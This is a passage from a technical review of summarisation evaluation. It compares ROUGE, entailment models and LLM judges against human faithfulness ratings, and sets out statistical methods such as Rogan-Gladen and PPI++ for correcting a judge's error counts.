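Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, tested five versions of BART on medical evidence. Each version wrote a conclusion from reports of clinical trials, and the reference was the conclusion of a systematic review of the same trials. A doctor rated the conclusions for 100 reviews from the development set, in random order and without knowing which version had written them. The last column gives how many conclusions the doctor rated above 3 out of 5 for factual agreement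 with the reference.

| Version | ROUGE-L, development set | ROUGE-L, test set | Rated factual, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.4 | 26.5 | 40 |
| Extra training on trial reports | 26.3 | 26.9 | 34 |
| Extra training, key passages marked | 26.8 | 26.6 | 54 |
| Extra training, large and reliable trials first | 26.7 | 26.7 | 46 |
| Extra training, both changes | 26.5 | 26.5 | 47 |

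The scores span only half a ROUGE point, while the number of factual conclusions ranges from 34 to 54. On the development set, ROUGE-L happened to order nine of the ten pairs correctly. On the test set, the version that the doctor rated least factual had the highest score. An evaluator going by the scores could therefore have picked the best or the worst version, depending on which set of reviews the scores came from.

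Wallace and colleagues also tested whether ROUGE-L predicted the ratings of all 500 conclusions. The relationship was positive but not significant (p ≈ 0.18), which implies a correlation of only about 0.06. The test favored ROUGE, because the doctor compared the conclusions with the same references that ROUGE used. But the ratings were noisy, since a second doctor's factuality ratings on one sample of ten reviews agreed with the first's hardly better than chance. Such differences in strictness could hide a weak relationship. An automatic check of whether the conclusion and the reference both reported a significant effect did predict the ratings, but it explained only 5% of their variation.

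### Long documents

ROUGE can be informative about the content of a set of summaries but useless for judging their factual accuracy. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, had three annotators judge 204 summaries of scientific papers and 204 of government reports. Relevance was the share of the reference's main ideas that the summary contained. Factual consistency was the share of the summary's sentences that had none of FRANK's seven types of error.

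| Pearson correlation with | Relevance, papers | Relevance, reports | Consistency, papers | Consistency, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

ROUGE-1 had the highest correlation with relevance of all the metrics tested, but none of its correlations with consistency differed significantly from zero. The best metric for consistency was a version of BARTScore, which measures the probability that a summarisation model assigns to the summary, given the source. That version used a model trained on similar documents, and its correlation with consistency was 0.32 on the papers and 0.51 on the reports.

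The relevance result seems to conflict with the study of news summaries by Kryściński and colleagues, in which ROUGE had a Pearson correlation of at most 0.07 with relevance. Koh and colleagues suggest that ROUGE works better on long documents because they use formal language. The two studies also defined relevance differently, which probably matters too. Koh's annotators looked for the ideas in the reference summary, which ROUGE also uses for comparison, while Kryściński's raters judged whether a summary had selected the important content from the article.

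The negative correlations with consistency may partly reflect how Koh and colleagues built their summarisers. Half of the versions received only source sentences that a program had chosen for their overlap with the reference. This raised their ROUGE scores, but the disconnected sentences often led to more factual errors. Without these versions, the correlations might have been closer to zero or slightly positive.

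### Grammar

ROUGE did no better on fluency than on faithfulness. In the study by Kryściński and colleagues, its Pearson correlation with fluency was at most 0.08 for all 13 systems with one reference, and its Kendall correlation was 0.27 to 0.29. The Pearson correlation was slightly higher for the extractive systems, at 0.13 to 0.14. Those systems copy sentences from the article and should rarely make grammatical errors, so the raters were probably responding to some other aspect of sentence quality.

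None of the news studies correlated ROUGE with a separate yes/no label for ungrammatical summaries. Wang and colleagues told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, which mixes the two faults. In FRANK, the errors that affected ROUGE-L include grammatical ones, but the analysis does not separate them from outside information. The Summary Loop study has separate labels, and ROUGE-1 ranks two of its three pairs of systems correctly for grammar, but three pairs are too few to support a conclusion. The earlier experiment is stronger evidence, because training a summariser only to raise ROUGE-L produced the least readable summaries in that experiment.

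### Comparing the summary with its source

The strongest result for word overlap comes from *Real-World Summarization*, the study of hotel highlights. There were no reference summaries, so Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood compared each highlight with the hotel description it came from. They tested the metrics on both sets of human labels, which covered 120 highlights with about 20 judgments each and 496 marked by pairs of crowd workers. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the signs changed so that a positive number means higher scores went with fewer reported errors.

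| Metric | About 20 people per highlight | Two crowd workers per highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Share of the highlight's words found in the description | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore, best version | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L, best version | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Simple word overlap explained about 40% of the variation in the ranks for the first set. Its correlation of 0.63 was close to the entailment model's 0.67, and 120 highlights are too few to show which was better. An older entailment model reached only 0.08, so a more sophisticated method is not always better than counting words.

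The correlations were much lower for the second set. The crowd workers' many false alarms are a likely reason. Two workers can also produce only three results (neither, one or both saw an error), a much coarser measure than a share of 20 people. The first set is therefore better evidence about the metrics, although it is small and covers only one kind of text.

Overlap with the source can follow human judgments when a summary stays close to the source's wording and its errors are mostly additions. For example, a hotel highlight that mentions a pool is probably wrong if the word "pool" is missing from the description. Consistent with this, counting only adjectives gave a correlation of 0.55, while counting only verbs gave 0.18, which suggests that people were reacting more to invented qualities than to wrong actions.

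Scoring by word overlap will probably fail when a system rearranges the source's words into a false statement or paraphrases the source correctly. Both problems appear in the invented article about the bridge that will close in June for eight months of repairs while a ferry runs.

| Summary | Words found in the article | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry will shut for eight months. | 7 of 7 | no |
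| The bridge opened in 1962. | 3 of 5 | no |
| Repairs will shut the crossing until early next year. | 4 of 9 | yes |

The false statement about the ferry has a perfect score, and the correct paraphrase has the lowest. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation causes the same problem, since adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning but hardly affects its overlap.

Results on news show the same limits. In FRANK, BERTScore computed against the source had a correlation with human judgments of 0.35 on CNN/DailyMail, where systems copy a lot, and 0.18 on XSum, where they rewrite more. When other researchers inserted errors into XSum references, ROUGE scores against the article barely changed. A system can also get a perfect overlap score with the source by copying any sentence from it, however unimportant. Maynez and colleagues warn of the same problem with entailment models, because an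 article always supports its own first sentence. They recommend combining an entailment measure with one that compares the summary with a reference.

### ROUGE as a test of correct answers

Researchers who study false answers from language models also use ROUGE, often counting an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this rule with three people's judgments of 200 answers to factual questions. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed.

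| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

Here precision is the share of flagged answers that were actually wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but poor at finding errors, which contradicts this table. If "agreement" means kappa, the figures are consistent with people judging 70 of the 200 answers wrong and ROUGE flagging 167, including 67 of those 70 and 100 that people accepted.

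Differences in length account for many of these false alarms. If the reference answer is one word and the model gives that word in a ten-word sentence, the F1 score is 2 × 1 ÷ (10 + 1) = 0.18, so the rule rejects a correct answer. Summaries and their references are usually closer in length, so this problem should affect them less.

ROUGE also looks worse on the 200 answers than it would on a random sample. On the full data from three question sets, *The Illusion of Progress* found that ROUGE was the closest of five metrics to the LLM judge's labels. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher on ROUGE than a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time for one language model's answers and 83% for another's. ROUGE therefore ranked these short answers fairly well, but a fixed cut-off of 0.3 rejected many correct ones.

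## Using human labels together with automatic scores

Human readers find errors that ROUGE misses, but most studies can afford to have them read only a few hundred summaries. Evaluators can combine the two methods by scoring every summary with a program, which can handle thousands, and having people label a random sample to find out how often the program is wrong.

| Task | Suitable method | Main weakness |
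|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a system's output has changed | ROUGE against fixed references | Does not show whether the change is for the better |
| Comparing content coverage | ROUGE with several good references, or a list of key facts | ROUGE penalises correct rewording |
| Finding summaries that may be unfaithful | Entailment model or LLM judge | Misses some errors and flags some correct summaries |
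| Estimating the error rate | Blind human labels on a random sample | Slow and expensive |
| Measuring how often the checker is wrong | The same human labels | A small sample contains few faulty summaries |

The first task is a regression check. A developer who changes a prompt or model version can summarise the same 500 articles again and compare the ROUGE scores. A drop of several points may mean the new version cuts summaries short or leaves some empty, and reading a few dozen summaries will show which. A steady score is less informative, because one wrong verb hardly affects ROUGE.

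The choice of automatic scorer for screening depends partly on cost. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that LLM judges agree well with people but require access to a strong model and add a cost for every query. An entailment model is cheaper, but it has to be tested on the texts in question. On the hotel highlights, one such model agreed well with human judgments and an older one hardly at all. A third option is a small model trained specifically for checking. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a checker with 8 billion parameters that outperformed the general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks.

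### Why faithfulness scores need company

Large language models rarely copy at such length, but their summaries can still be faithful while leaving out most of the important content. Zhou and colleagues measured coverage and faithfulness separately for 28 models. An LLM judge calculated the share of a conversation's key facts that each summary covered and the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supported.

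| Model | Key facts covered | Summary facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 96.1% |

The three models are almost indistinguishable by faithfulness alone. Faithfulness and coverage of key facts can also move in opposite directions. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering covered more of the key facts than the ordinary version (69% compared with 60%), but was less faithful (93.9% compared with 95.3%).

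Coverage does not show whether a lower error rate came from more copying, so an evaluator should also record the technique labels, or at least the average length of the copied spans.

### How well LLM judges find errors

The first LLM judges agreed poorly with human annotators. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) had three models rate the faithfulness of summaries in the FRANK collection from 1 to 5. The partial correlations with human judgments were 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and −0.09 for Google's PaLM-2. ROUGE had reached 0.12 to 0.14 on the same collection. The prompt asked for a single number without an explanation, which may have contributed to the poor results.

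Newer automatic judges usually check one sentence or fact at a time. In their study of news summaries from AI browsers, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite each summary as sentences that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names. The model then labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Its labels matched human ones on 94% of 880 sentences from 90 summaries.

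The judge's 94% agreement with the final human labels is a strong result, but a judge that called every sentence "supported" might have matched people about 83% of the time, since GPT-5.5 found about 83% of sentences supported across the whole study. Two annotators agreed with each other on only 87% of a subsample, but this does not show that the judge is more accurate than a person, because the 87% is based on the annotators' first answers, while the 94% is based on labels finalized after they had resolved their disagreements.

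Labeling mistakes on sentences also add up over a summary. These summaries had about ten sentences each, so a judge that mislabels 6% of sentences, with independent errors, would mislabel at least one sentence in about 45% of summaries, though not every wrong label changes the verdict on the summary.

In the customer-support study, Wu and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o judge against the expert auditor's labels. It caught 73% of the untruthful cases, compared with 46% for the annotators, and was about 15 times faster. But only 41% of the cases it flagged were untruthful, not much better than the one third for the annotators. The GPT-4o judge was therefore the better screening tool, but the number of cases it flagged would have greatly overstated the error rate.

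On the hotel highlights, GPT-4o marked 556 errors, while two sets of crowd workers marked 320 and 315. The crowd workers had already marked too many, so GPT-4o's count was far too high. *Real-World Summarization* reports the opposite problem with o3-mini, which marked very few errors, though accurately. Telling the models to be more lenient and showing them an example of a correct highlight increased the number of marks. These are older models, and the poor human labels make it hard to tell how well any of them located the errors. Still, two models from the same company failed in opposite directions, which is a good reason to test a judge on the texts it will check.

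Zhou and colleagues also found that the choice of model made a large difference. They tested seven models as judges on 2,625 facts that graduate students had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported facts a judge accepts and the share of unsupported facts it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The scores ranged from 75% for Qwen3-Next to 87% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which they then used as the judge for the whole study.

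Even with a balanced accuracy of 87%, DeepSeek-V3.2 misses many errors. It flagged only about 5% of all the facts in the study, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 5% of the supported ones. If the test facts were typical, that accuracy means it caught only 74% to 80% of the unsupported facts.

Results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 human-annotated datasets for checking claims against documents, have improved only slightly. Qwen3-32B had an average balanced accuracy of 77.6% in *HalluGuard* (2025). *GauntletScore* (November 2026) reached 79.5%, matching the best published checkers. It scored between 75% and 80% on the four datasets of summaries. Some of the remaining error may come from the wrong "faithful" labels that Zhang and colleagues found in AggreFact.

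Judges can also favour their own writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five models rated summaries by all five and by human writers. Excluding each model's ratings of its own work, the human summaries scored 0.49 points higher than Claude's for faithfulness on a five-point scale. Including Claude's ratings of its own summaries reduced the gap to 0.26. Because Claude was only one of five judges, it must have rated its own summaries more than a point higher than the others did. The judge should therefore come from a different model family than the systems it compares.

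### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose a judge flags 18% of 5,000 summaries. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some faulty summaries have no flag. To correct the count, the evaluator needs two rates from a sample that people have labelled:

- the catch rate, or the share of faulty summaries that the judge flags (here 80%)
- the pass rate, or the share of clean summaries that it accepts (here 92%)

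Flags come from faulty summaries that the judge catches and from clean ones that it wrongly rejects:

flag rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × (1 − pass rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate + pass rate − 1) ÷ (catch rate + pass rate − 1)

In the example, the estimated share of faulty summaries is (0.18 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.72, or about 14%, which is about 700 of the 5,000 summaries. The judge caught about 560 of these, missed about 140, and wrongly flagged about 340 others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests in general.

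The human-labelled sample must not depend on the judge's verdicts. If people read only flagged summaries, they will never see an error the judge missed, and the catch rate will look like 100%.

### The uncertainty from a small sample

Suppose the two rates come from 200 randomly chosen summaries, of which people found 25 faulty and 175 clean. The judge flagged 20 of the 25 and accepted 161 of the 175. A catch rate based on 25 summaries is imprecise, and the correction carries that uncertainty into the result. Lee and colleagues give the standard error as

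SE = √(f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² × p(1 − p)/m₀ + e² × c(1 − c)/m₁) ÷ (c + p − 1)

where f is the flag rate, n the number of summaries judged, e the corrected error rate, p the pass rate, c the catch rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of clean and faulty summaries in the human sample. In the example, SE is 3.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 20%. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, which hardly changes it here.)

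Running the judge on more summaries, even an unlimited number, would shrink the margin only from 5.9 points to 5.7. Using 800 human labels instead of 200 would shrink it to about 3.2 points. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the pass rate, because most summaries are clean and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all the clean ones.

The corrected estimate is also less precise than the human labels alone. People found 25 faulty summaries in 200, or 12.5%, with a margin of 4.6 points. The correction uses the sample only to measure the judge and ignores how many of the summaries were faulty. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the correction, starts from the human rate and adjusts it:

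estimate = human error rate + λ × (flag rate on all summaries − flag rate in the human sample)

The judge flagged 17% of the sample and 18% of all 5,000 summaries, so the sample was probably slightly cleaner than the rest. The best weight λ depends on how closely the judge's flags match the human labels, and here it is about 0.54.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 12.5% | ±4.6 points |
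| Judge's count, corrected | 13.9% | ±5.9 points |
| Human rate, adjusted with PPI++ | 13.0% | ±3.6 points |

With PPI++, 200 human labels are about as informative as 325 without a judge. PPI++ is the better choice when the human sample is drawn at random from the summaries being evaluated. The correction is more useful when the sample has a different share of faulty summaries than the set being evaluated, for instance because it comes from an earlier month. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is still valid in that case, as long as the judge's catch and pass rates have not changed.

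The correction becomes unreliable when errors are rare. If the judge flags only 6% of summaries but wrongly flags 8% of clean ones, the formula gives an error rate of −3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to pairs of reviewers' comments and set such results to zero, but a zero estimate does not mean there are no errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 faults, and no correction could recover them.

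### Why each system needs its own correction

A judge's catch and pass rates depend on the kinds of errors in the summaries it checks. Suppose the judge in the example flags 12% of a second system's summaries. With the old rates, the corrected error rate is (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ 0.72, or about 6%, which makes the second system look much better than the first. But suppose the second system's errors are subtler, such as dropped hedges instead of wrong names, and the judge catches only half of them while accepting 97% of the clean summaries. The error rate is then (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 0.47, or about 19%, and the second system is worse than the first.

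Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data, although with exam questions instead of summaries. Two LLM judges marked answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as the catch rate plus the pass rate minus 1, the number the correction divides by. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' results with one model's rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In mathematics, the judges' quality differed less between the two models, and the corrections worked better.

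An evaluator should have people label some summaries from every system being compared, and repeat the labeling when the judge or the type of source changes. This matters most when the judge is weak, because the correction then divides by a small number, which magnifies any mismatch. If the human labels are too lenient, the corrected scores will be too.

### How current summarisers perform

The browser study gives a good picture of news summaries in early 2026. Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from three browsers in February and March.

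| Browser | Supported sentences | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (Copilot) | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Chrome (Gemini) | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |

On average, 17.2% of sentences failed the faithfulness rule, but only 2.5% contradicted the article. In a sample the researchers read, most failures were imprecise wording or added background that tended to be true. They estimated that fewer than 1% of all sentences contained made-up claims.

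Error rates are higher per summary than per sentence or per fact. If 2.5% of sentences contained a contradiction and errors were independent, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. The models in Zhou and colleagues' study wrote about 22 facts per summary, so at 96% faithfulness, more than half of the summaries could contain an unsupported fact. The true figures are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster and some flagged errors are false alarms.

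Studies disagree on whether the best models are now more faithful than human writers.

| | *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Novels, research papers, news, recorded talks, EU laws | Conversations, including chats, meetings and screenplays |
| Models | Five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 |
| Human summaries | The datasets' references, plus 120 newly written | The datasets' references |
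| Measures of faithfulness | Blind human ratings, and automatic checks of individual claims | An LLM judge's check of individual facts against the conversation |
| More faithful | Human summaries | All 28 models |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the conversation supported 81.6% of the facts in the human references and 91.0% to 96.4% of those in the models' summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* instead found human summaries more faithful than the models'. The age of the models does not explain the conflict, because the models that lost to human writers were newer. The prompts don't seem to explain it either. Zhou and colleagues simply asked for a summary, and the human advantage in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* grew with a similarly short prompt.

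The conflict comes partly from how annotators treat true facts that are not in the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* normally checked claims against both the source and the web, so it accepted these facts. When the researchers repeated the check with the source alone, the human summaries fell behind all five models on science news, where journalists often add background that is not in the research paper. But the human summaries stayed ahead on the other four datasets, so the treatment of added facts cannot explain the whole conflict.

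Reference quality probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues describe many of their references as sparse or overly compressed, and those for city council meetings average about three sentences. Brevity alone would reduce coverage more than faithfulness, but hurried or careless writing could reduce both. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, newly commissioned summaries had a larger lead in faithfulness than the original references did on every dataset.

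A third possibility is that the checkers treated the models differently. With the source alone, human summaries scored 69% to 85% in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, a range that includes the 81.6% in the conversation study. The models scored 72% to 80%, far below the 91% to 96% for conversations. The two studies used different checkers and different texts, so it is unclear from these figures whether the checkers or the texts raised the models' scores. Zhou and colleagues also tested their judge only on summaries written by models, so its false-alarm rate on human references is unknown. A blind human check of a sample of those references, mixed with the models' summaries, would settle the question for that dataset.

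### What to report

A report of an evaluation that combines human labels with automatic scores should state:

- the sources, the number of summaries and how the evaluator chose them, with the version, prompt and length limit of each system
- the definition of an error, with the treatment of true additions, and whether the rates are per summary, sentence or fact
- who the annotators were, what they could not see, how well they agreed before any discussion, and how their labels became one
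- the rates of unfaithful and ungrammatical summaries, each with its count and a 95% interval
- content coverage, and the technique labels or the average length of copied spans
- the version of ROUGE and the origin of the references
- the judge's model, version and prompt, and its catch and pass rates for each system, with the counts behind them
- the judge's raw flag rate beside the corrected one, and the method of correction
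- where readers can find the individual labels for every article and system
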